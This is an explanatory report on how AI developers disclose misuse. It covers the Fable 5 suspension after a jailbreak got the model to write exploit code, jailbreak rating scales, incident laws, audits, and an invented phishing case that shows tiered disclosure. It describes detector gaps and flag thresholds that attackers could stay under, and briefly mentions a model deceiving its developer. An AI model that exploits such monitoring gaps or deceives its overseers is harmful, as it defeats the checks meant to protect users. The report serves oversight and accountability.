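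### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, for nearly three weeks after outsiders reported a flaw in the model's safeguards. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

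According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials themselves had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

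In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior administration official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said this had damaged the government's trust. Both sides had an interest in blaming the other, and the published accounts don't show who was right.

Neither account supports the conclusion that the government punished Anthropic for being open. Anthropic says another company's research revealed the flaw, so Anthropic couldn't have kept it quiet by publishing less. Other developers might still allow less outside testing of their models, or put tighter limits on what testers can report, because they fear that even a minor finding could lead to a product being taken off the market.

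An agreed scale for rating jailbreaks might reduce that risk. Anthropic has drafted one with several partners, including Amazon. It gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do with existing tools. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would probably get that rating. But Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute and has an interest in low ratings, so officials would have good reason to want their own assessment.

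Anthropic also promised to show the government its threat reports before publication. This could help officials warn victims sooner. Officials might also ask Anthropic to leave out something embarrassing, and Anthropic could find it hard to refuse because its newest models have just been suspended.

### What openness can improve

The Amazon episode also shows that outsiders can help correct safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block a technique that its own testing had apparently missed. Outsiders can find more of these gaps when they know what a safeguard is supposed to stop, but someone at the company has to read their reports. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and that he got only an automated reply.

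Customers benefit from published details even if they never test them. A company that attacks its clients' systems to find weaknesses can learn from Anthropic's list that Fable 5 is meant to block this work, and choose another tool. A bank deciding whether to use zero data retention can weigh the added privacy against the loss of monitoring if someone tells it how much monitoring it would lose.

Openness can also put pressure on developers to improve. Swire expected public flaws to give software companies an incentive to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains a difference between two of Anthropic's reporting programmes. Since the Fable dispute, anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish them after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme for biological and other weapons still requires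 a confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's consent to publish. Their explanation is plausible, although details about weapons may also call for more secrecy.

Pressure on developers can also make their safeguards worse for legitimate users. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If customers and officials looked only at recall, developers could raise it by flagging more harmless requests, so they should also publish the false positive rate.

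## Who can check the claims: auditors, regulators and rivals

Even if a developer published its detectors' recall, false positive rate and the date of every ban, readers would have to take its word for them. In the freight fraudster's case, the developer held the logs, decided whether to write about him and left out the phishing email its model wrote. It also had a reason to look vigilant, because its customers and regulators read the report.

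A developer's choice of cases can mislead readers even if every sentence in its report is true. Suppose a developer investigates 100 operations in a year and its safeguards stop 40 before they do any harm. If it publishes ten cases and takes nine from those 40, a reader who treats the ten as a representative sample will think the safeguards work 90% of the time. Anthropic's preference for notable and novel cases could make its safeguards look less effective than they are, since the most novel attacks may have got furthest. Readers can't correct for either bias without knowing how many cases the developer left out and why.

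### OpenAI and the data-centre campaign

OpenAI had an unusually direct interest in the subject of its June 2026 report. The report described one Chinese campaign against American data centres and another linked to accounts that attacked OpenAI itself. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) pointed out that in January OpenAI had announced a $500 million investment in SB Energy and a lease on a 1.2-gigawatt data-centre site in Texas. Five days before OpenAI published its report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups were accusing China-linked actors of encouraging opposition to data centres. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI".

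An interested party can still be right, so the evidence matters more than its motive. OpenAI made five main claims, and the support for them varies widely.

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence it published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in China produced posts against data centres | A description of prompts in Simplified Chinese, screenshots of the posts on X, and three hashtags | The posts, by searching for the hashtags |
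| They probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients | A general fit with China's commercial propaganda industry | Almost nothing |
| The X accounts attacking OpenAI probably belonged to the second campaign's network | Reposts, similar creation dates, and quotations of the same post within hours | Some of the links, from screenshots |
| Those accounts' stories of compromised ChatGPT data were "entirely false" | OpenAI's own statement | Nothing |
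| Neither campaign had much effect | A statement that most posts from the second campaign got little or no visible engagement | Only what X's data would show |

The evidence is weakest where OpenAI's own reputation is at stake. None of the accounts spreading the stories about compromised data had posted text written by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no prompts that could connect them to anyone. It relied on their public behaviour on X, which had already suspended them on its own initiative. OpenAI called the link likely rather than certain, and admitted that it couldn't identify the institution behind the second campaign.

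OpenAI's low impact rating makes its report more credible, because a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to put a campaign against itself in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. Still, Novaknown noted that the report had no totals for accounts, views or engagement, so readers couldn't confirm the rating. Readers can also accept the report's findings without accepting OpenAI's argument that the campaigns were significant even though they failed. OpenAI based that argument on the fact that they showed Chinese operators testing messages that attacked a foundation of American technological leadership.

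On the day of publication, Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, answered the obvious criticism by telling reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the campaign succeeded (WNYC, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). His statement was clear, but he couldn't control how others used the report. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

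### How a hashtag let an outsider check

In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 that posted about AI and energy policy. Axios covered the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), although X had published no figures for how many people saw the posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs AI businesses that depend on data centres.

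Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre at Clemson University that studies online disinformation, checked X's claim that Chinese bots fuelled the backlash against data centres. In June he had told NPR that his team hadn't found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. This time he took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it in an archive of suspended accounts, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June. Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

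The check supported OpenAI's claims that the campaign existed and that it failed, but couldn't establish who had paid for it. Linvill's search also found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and The Next Web had not seen the spreadsheet behind his figures. But the timing makes it hard to blame these posts for the growing opposition. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in the summer, months after the posts stopped.

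Linvill needed only a hashtag and an archive, but outside researchers used to get much more from the platforms. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of social media takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, often using data that the platforms had supplied. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the American midterm elections. About 84% of the 705,864 tweets (592,333) had no likes.

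DiResta's rule was that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and the researchers could test both. They could follow a campaign onto other platforms, where Twitter couldn't see it, and judge whether the evidence justified the company's attribution, which it sometimes didn't. For example, login records might show that a network operated from China but not whether the government directed it. An AI developer could support similar checks by giving researchers the public posts it has matched to banned accounts, without having to hand over any private conversations.

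### When a second company sees the same attackers

Another company's evidence is most useful when it comes from a different source. Anthropic could read what the Russian group GTG-20006 asked Claude to do, while Microsoft studied the group's malware and the hotel networks through which it reached travellers. Both Anthropic's report and Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) link the group to Midnight Blizzard.

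This is good evidence that the hotel attacks happened and that Anthropic hadn't mistaken a security test for espionage. The malware's comments about Microsoft's detection signatures also fit Anthropic's account of attackers who kept rebuilding it. But only Anthropic had the conversations showing that AI agents did this work. Microsoft's findings don't confirm how much the agents did by themselves, or whether Anthropic could have stopped the group sooner.

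The two attributions aren't fully independent either. Microsoft published in July, and in September Anthropic described its own attribution as "consistent with public reporting". Investigators who already know a rival's conclusion may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it. The same doubt applies to X and OpenAI. Linvill thought their cases were clearly connected, and TechSpot (2026) noticed that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. X hasn't explained whether it found the network itself or started from what OpenAI had published. Companies could settle such questions by stating when they first identified a group and what they had received from others by then.

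An outside organisation that publishes a developer's data may not have checked it independently. The telecoms company Verizon included data from Anthropic in its 2026 report on data breaches, published in May. According to the blogger jcmunera, the data covered 793 attackers who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, and the typical attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques. Guru and colleagues published their longer analysis of 832 accounts two weeks after Verizon's report.

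Anthropic had already taken action against all of the 793, so the data doesn't cover the attackers it missed. Unless Verizon also read the conversations, any innocent user whom Anthropic had wrongly labelled an attacker would appear in both publications. Verizon contributes by putting the data beside evidence from real breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that, for the first time, more breaches began with a software flaw (31%) than with stolen credentials. Readers can compare this with what attackers asked Claude to do, and a large difference would be worth investigating.

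### Scores based on what companies disclose

Two outside projects score AI companies on their openness or safety, though neither can inspect the logs behind a threat report. One of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is run by researchers at Stanford and other universities and checks companies against 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

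The index measures disclosure, not performance. If an indicator covered whether companies publish their detectors' recall, a company that reported 40% would earn the same point as one that reported 90%. This is a strength, because a company loses nothing by publishing an unflattering figure. But earning the point would not be evidence that the figure was correct.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The experts can compare a company's promises with its published record and notice unanswered questions, but they can't tell whether the model really refused the freight fraudster, or how many others like him it helped.

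### METR's access to Anthropic

Checking those things requires access to internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The review shows what such access can achieve, although it covered the speed of AI research, not misuse. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

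METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Nobody compiling an outside index could have established this from Anthropic's public documents. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the decision to what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced it.

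The public version is much harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. That may be a good reason, but readers must then trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR was willing to contradict the company in public. A second reviewer with the same access could show whether the conclusion depended on METR's judgement.

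A review of misuse detection should need fewer redactions, because an outsider with access like METR's could audit random samples of banned, flagged and unflagged accounts and publish only broad error rates. The reviewer would have to choose the samples, because letting the developer choose them would create the same selection problem that threat reports have.

The reviewer should also publish a short description of anything the developer removed and state whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion by itself. Readers could then tell whether the developer removed only a few names or material they need to follow the main argument.

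### Incident laws and the cases they miss

METR depended on Anthropic for access, whereas a government can demand information from companies that don't want to share it. However, most of the new AI laws concern disasters and don't cover everyday misuse.

| Rule | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
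| New York's RAISE Act | A state office that oversees AI developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Voluntary for developers, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |

These rules cover little of a typical threat report, as California's definition of a critical safety incident shows. The definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also includes deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The freight fraudster's case falls far short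 of this definition. The fake dating apps probably don't meet it either, despite their 25,000 or more targets, and nor does a hacking campaign like GTG-1002, which broke into only a handful of organisations.

The European code covers more. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the definition includes cyberattacks. A campaign like GTG-1002 might qualify. If so, Anthropic, which spent ten days mapping that campaign, would have had to send its first report halfway through the investigation. The code allows for this because signatories can send updates and a final report later.

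The public would see little of what companies report under either regime. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Companies must publish safety documents, but can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under the European code, companies give the AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish at most a summary without the sensitive parts.

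None of the three rules requires a company to disclose the share of misuse its detectors catch, the share of traffic they examine or the scores at which they act. Safety frameworks do include thresholds, but these usually mark how capable a model has to be before the company adds safeguards. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) summarises SB 53 as requiring published safety frameworks and disclosures about how companies assess and reduce risk. A company could meet those requirements by accurately describing a detector that misses most attackers.

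SB 53 has two other provisions that could help readers of threat reports. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, so a developer that exaggerated its safeguards against biological weapons could face a penalty. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. These employees may be the only people outside management who have seen both the logs and the published account. Neither provision would apply to a misleading statement about phishing.

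Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits under SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to make large developers undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Their value for checking threat reports will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework could approve a detector that catches just 40% of phishing attempts, as long as the company hadn't promised better in the framework.

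### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act, under which social media platforms report precision and recall figures, comes closest to requiring the missing numbers. OpenAI's duties under the Act will grow considerably in January 2027, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. That category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.

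Under the designation, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates for elections, public security and public health, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. Companies must by law consider deliberate manipulation of their services, including through fake accounts, so an assessment should cover some of the influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports. Independent auditors will examine OpenAI's compliance every year and will have a right to see the relevant data. Since the duties start only in January, the first audit may not be public until 2028.

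Once the authorities have vetted them, researchers can also request internal data to study risks in the EU and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. A researcher could ask how many accounts OpenAI's detectors had flagged for election manipulation and how many of those OpenAI later cleared. OpenAI could ask the authorities to amend the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security.

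It isn't yet clear how far this applies beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a hybrid service because its chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web, and the Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They argue that chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, auditors could examine how ChatGPT selects news sources but ignore the conversations in which fraudsters write their emails. The developer interface, where businesses and many attackers use OpenAI's models, resembles a search engine even less.

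OpenAI will also be able to remove material from the published audits and risk assessments if it is confidential, would create significant security weaknesses or could harm users. But the regulators, unlike the readers of METR's review, will get the complete version and the company's reasons for each removal. They can therefore challenge a redaction that only protects the company from embarrassment.

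### Whether American law can compel disclosure

An American legislature that wanted to require the same figures would face a First Amendment problem, because forcing a company to publish information regulates its speech. The leading case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, but warned that xAI might still win.

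The outcome could depend on which of three tests the courts apply, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain.

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
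| *Zauderer*, for some required commercial disclosures | The information is factual and uncontroversial, and the burden is reasonable | The law survives |

The judge in the xAI case used the middle test. He accepted that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare products, but doubted that the most lenient test applied beyond misleading advertisements, its original setting. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the institute's argument for a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products. The parties were still filing their arguments after the institute submitted its brief on 22 July.

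An earlier Ninth Circuit decision is more relevant to threat reports. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court objected that the state was making companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". But it suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

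Lawmakers who want figures from AI developers could draw on that distinction. If a law required a company to report how well it prevents "harmful influence", the company would have to adopt the state's view of what is harmful. Lawmakers could instead require a number, such as the share of planted phishing accounts that the company's detector caught, using the company's own definition of phishing. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts, not judgements, and to connect them to products that customers might compare. A requirement to report that number would still have to survive whichever test the Ninth Circuit chooses. If the court applies strict scrutiny to AB 2013, even a single recall figure could be difficult to require.

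## Matching the level of detail to the audience

Some details that would be risky in a public report are safe to share with an auditor, and a bank can act on some that most readers couldn't use. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to share findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", but the page doesn't explain what each receives. A company can also serve one audience well and neglect another. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found regular, detailed misuse reports from Anthropic but no published framework for reporting serious incidents.

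Several proposals written for purposes other than threat reports specify more precisely who should see which information, or what a standard report should contain. Most don't cover misuse monitoring, but developers could borrow parts of each.

### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological safety tests by who should see them.

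| Audience | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, methods in outline, models tested\*, example tasks\*, main findings\* and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\* and ways of boosting the model's performance\* |
| The few people who need the details to reduce the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data and private test sets |

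Eight of the forum's 18 categories have an asterisk, which means that the right audience may depend on the result. For example, a company can normally name the model it tested, but shouldn't if the test found a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks.

The forum's default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't do harm. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* instead advises testers to be as open as possible, except about dangerous datasets, methods that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. When nobody knows whether a detail would help attackers, the forum's default keeps it private, while the Canadian one probably makes it public. For threat reports, the forum's default suits jailbreaks that still work, and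 the Canadian one suits error rates, which reveal much less.

Neither document covers monitoring of real users. The forum's most private tier is meant mainly for people who can fix a weakness, but a threat report also needs readers who can check it. Other proposals include such readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes giving key information to independent experts, who would advise developers and governments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests combining brief public disclosures, redacted reports and secure audits.

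### Standard formats, and whether they cover misuse

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) came closest to covering misuse monitoring. Its proposal was modelled on social media transparency reports. Google published an early one in 2010, and more than 60 companies were publishing them by 2015. But each company chose its own statistics, so it could leave out the unflattering ones. Bommasani and colleagues wanted AI developers to report on a fixed list of 100 items chosen by outsiders. The list included how often users broke the rules, how accurately the company detected this, and whether users could appeal. A company that wouldn't disclose an item would leave it blank in the report and, where possible, explain why.

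Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which used the same list, and the average score rose from 37 to 58, but most of that gain disappeared the next year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, but the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic. They had also rewritten the list, which now includes items on whether companies disclose misuse incidents and enforcement statistics, but none on how accurately companies detect misuse.

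*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting how models perform on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Companies following it would report the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the results are and what result would have changed their conclusion. The checklist assesses how well a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to areas such as hacking, but it would need new questions to cover live monitoring, such as how much traffic a detector examines.

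STREAM has a useful rule for details that are too dangerous to publish. The company gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers reporting in the other direction, from outsiders to developers. The researchers studied 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They then built a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters state early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. An engineer could use FLARE-AI to report that a model writes phishing emails, but the report wouldn't show how many such emails the developer's monitoring had missed.

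Developers told Longpre and colleagues that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model version and whether the user reached the model through a website, the developer interface or another company's product. Most existing forms for reporting flaws record only the model's name. Customers reading a threat report need the same details to work out whether a case affects the product they use.

### One fraud campaign, written three times

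The freight fraudster made only three requests, which is too few to show how these choices work in practice, so here is a larger invented case. A group poses as building suppliers and emails the suppliers' customers to say that the bank details for payment have changed. Builders who believe the emails pay their next invoice to the fraudsters. The group uses the developer's chat product, which runs a model called Larch 4. It also uses batch processing, a service on the developer interface that takes many requests at once and returns the answers later. That service runs a cheaper model, Larch 4 Mini.

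The developer publishes this version on 30 June:

> Between 4 May and 1 June, a group used our models to write emails that impersonated building suppliers and asked customers to pay invoices into new bank accounts. It had five accounts in our chat product (Larch 4) and two that used batch processing (Larch 4 Mini). The group made 214 requests for fraudulent material. In the chat product, the model declined 22 of 60 requests, a classifier blocked six and the model answered 32. In batch processing, the model declined 12 of 154 and answered 142. Our fraud detector did not cover batch requests. It flagged some chat requests, but nobody reviewed the flags. A bank told us about the group on 29 May, and we banned the accounts on 1 June. We alerted an email provider, two banks and another AI developer on 2 June, and the police on 3 June. We identified 74 targeted companies and reached 61. On 16 June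 we published the group's four domains, including harrow-timber-accounts.example. The group used phishing (T1566) and impersonation (T1656). We recommend calling a supplier on a number you already have before changing its bank details. Our detector has covered batch requests since 22 June. We are withholding its settings and the prompts that worked, and will review both decisions by 30 June next year.

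A builder can learn from this how to avoid the fraud. A business customer can see from the refusal figures that protection was weaker in batch processing, where the safeguards stopped 8% of the requests, than in chat, where they stopped 47%.

Partners get their version four weeks earlier, on 2 June. Its AMBER label under the Traffic Light Protocol allows them to warn their own customers.

> **To all partners:** A group active since 4 May is impersonating building suppliers to redirect invoice payments. A bank alerted us on 29 May, and we banned seven accounts on 1 June. We have attached four domains and two sending addresses, with the dates we first and last saw each. The techniques are T1566 and T1656. Please tell us if you find other victims.
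>
> **To the two banks only:** We have attached three account numbers that appear in the false invoices. The holders may not know what their accounts are being used for.
>
> **To the AI developer only:** The group used Larch 4 in chat and Larch 4 Mini in batch processing. By our first count, the models answered about four in five requests. We have attached three prompts that worked and the pattern of the group's sign-ups. Our fraud detector does not examine batch requests, and we expect to fix this by 22 June. Please check whether yours examines them, and please do not pass this on.
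>
> **Update to all partners, 22 June:** Our fraud detector now examines batch requests.

Vetted partners therefore need different levels of detail. The banks can freeze payments without seeing any prompts, and the email provider doesn't need to know about the gap in batch monitoring. The other AI developer does need to know about it, because it may have the same gap and the group may already have moved to its service.

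The auditor's version follows on 15 July, along with both earlier versions and access to the logs.

> Our detector first flagged the group on 19 May, 15 days after its first request. It flagged 11 chat requests and blocked six of them. It flags requests at a score of 0.70 and blocks them at 0.90. An account went to a reviewer only after four flags in 24 hours, and none of these accounts had more than three. We had known since January that the detector did not examine batch requests and had planned to fix this in September. When we searched the batch records we still had, we found three more groups running similar frauds. We could not search the records of customers with zero data retention, who account for 12% of batch traffic. The detector now adds up flags across accounts that share a payment card. After the change, it caught 26 of 40 fraudulent accounts that outside testers planted in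 batch processing. The number of legitimate accounts sent to reviewers each week rose from 210 to 340. This was one of 31 fraud cases we closed between April and June, and we have published three of them. We have attached the full list, all 214 requests with their outcomes, the names of the partners we told and copies of what we sent them.

The auditor can see that the developer knew about the gap for months, which matters in judging whether it acted responsibly. The list of 31 cases shows whether the three published ones were typical. The Canadian guide recommends reporting a range with almost every test result. For the result of 26 out of 40 planted accounts (65%), that range would be roughly 50% to 78%.

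### Why each detail goes where it does

| Field | Who gets it | Reason | Would informed people disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of first activity, detection and ban | Everyone | Shows how long the misuse lasted | Not much |
| Products and model versions | Everyone | Customers can check whether the case affects them | Not much |
| Refusals per attempt | Everyone, by product | Reveals weak protection without revealing how to get past it | Somewhat, because a low rate may attract copycats |
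| What monitoring missed | The auditor and the other AI developer; the public once fixed | Attackers could use an open gap | Yes |
| Exact thresholds and review rules | The auditor | The group could stay below four flags a day | Yes |
| Sample prompts | Their purpose to everyone; working prompts to the AI developer and auditor | Readers can understand the fraud without them | Yes |
| Domains | Partners at once; the public after two weeks | Builders need to search their own email | Somewhat, over the delay |
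| Bank account numbers | The banks, police and auditor | The holders may be innocent | Not much |
| Attack techniques | Everyone | They are already in a public catalogue | Not much |
| Partners told, and when | Kinds and dates to everyone; names to the auditor | Some partners may not want attackers to know that they help | Somewhat |
| Changes made afterwards | A summary to everyone; settings to the auditor | Customers need to know whether the problem remains | Not much |

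Guru and colleagues set a precedent for publishing techniques by releasing counts of the techniques used by hundreds of banned accounts, after removing anything that could identify the people behind them.

People who agree about the facts could still disagree about disclosing missed detections. Someone responsible for customers' security might want to disclose the gap in batch processing on 2 June, so that builders would be suspicious of any email about bank details. An investigator might reply that a general warning about the fraud would protect builders just as well without revealing the gap to other criminals. The investigator has the better argument because the fix took only three weeks. If it had been due in September, as originally planned, the case for telling customers sooner would have been much stronger.

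The Frontier Model Forum's experts had a similar disagreement about techniques for boosting a model's performance in tests. Many wanted companies to publish the techniques, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the forum suggested publishing something more general, such as the hours spent on them. The fraud detector's developer could likewise publish how many accounts its review rule sends to reviewers each week without publishing the rule itself. An academic studying false alarms might reasonably object that this number isn't enough to test whether the rule is fair.

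People disagree about publishing sample prompts because they are the best evidence of what the model would do but can also reveal jailbreaks. A researcher who sees only the developer's description can't tell whether the model answered an obviously fraudulent request or one that looked harmless. The developer could publish a few answered requests that didn't use a jailbreak, such as a plain request for a letter about new bank details. These would show how hard it is to tell fraudulent requests from legitimate ones.

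Some experts consulted by the forum also argued that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model *can't* do something dangerous. The same principle would suit threat reports. A developer should publish more evidence when it claims its safeguards stopped a campaign than when it admits they failed, because it has more reason to exaggerate a success.

### Publishing some details later

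A detail that is too risky to publish now may be harmless a year later. The forum would allow wider sharing of a model's weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Its brief doesn't specify what should happen if the weakness still hasn't been fixed when the period ends.

When to disclose a detail should depend on what it is. The domains in the fraud case lose value quickly, so a two-week delay gives partners enough time to act before the developer publishes them. The developer can disclose the gap in batch monitoring as soon as the gap is closed. It could publish the old review rule after a year, if that doesn't reveal the new one. Researchers could then study how well the old rule worked.

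Working prompts are harder, because fixing one model may not be enough. If a prompt also works on a model that anyone can download, nobody can fix every copy, and publishing the prompt after 12 months would still help criminals. When that period ends, someone outside the company should review whether to publish the prompts. The bank account numbers should stay private permanently, since publishing them could harm innocent people and wouldn't help the public much.

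Delay also makes it easy to forget. By next June the investigator may have left, and few managers will want to revisit an old failure. The public version therefore includes a review date, which serves the same purpose as the 30-day rule in the SAFE proposal.

### Four objections

Small developers may not be able to afford all this. Commenting on a proposed federal database of AI threats, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and lead to unnecessary data collection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies had to build costly systems to produce their figures, and that some critics would rather the companies had spent the money on reducing harm. Longpre and colleagues say that even FLARE-AI could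 favour large organisations, because they have the resources to process machine-readable reports.

Most of the public version, though, consists of facts that an investigator already has. Sorting 214 requests by outcome would take about seven hours at two minutes each. Estimating recall takes more work, and small developers would learn less from it. One that planted 20 accounts and caught 14 could conclude only that its recall was probably between 48% and 85%. Small developers could reasonably report dates, products, model versions and outcomes, and leave recall to larger companies or to a tester they share with other small developers. Exempting small developers entirely would be a mistake, because people banned by large developers may move to smaller ones.

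Companies could also save work by writing one report for several authorities. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reports on companies' own use of their models, intended to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. Nobody has yet offered a single standard for reports on misuse.

A standard format can also encourage companies to fill in boxes without revealing much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. In the fraud case, the developer could enter 19 May, when its software raised the first flag, as the date of detection. This would cut the apparent delay from 25 days to 15, even though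 nobody had looked at the flag. The Canadian guide warns that overly rigid templates encourage this kind of gaming. Clear definitions would help, but having an auditor check a few randomly chosen entries against the logs would help more.

A shared format does not make companies' figures comparable either. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM. All three covered a test of virology skills, but Google gave the margin of error and left out the scores of human experts, while the other two did the reverse. OpenAI used an easier version of the test, on which its new model, o3, and an older one, o1, both scored 59%. Its readers would have thought o3 was no more capable than o1, but on the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and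 o1 scored 35%.

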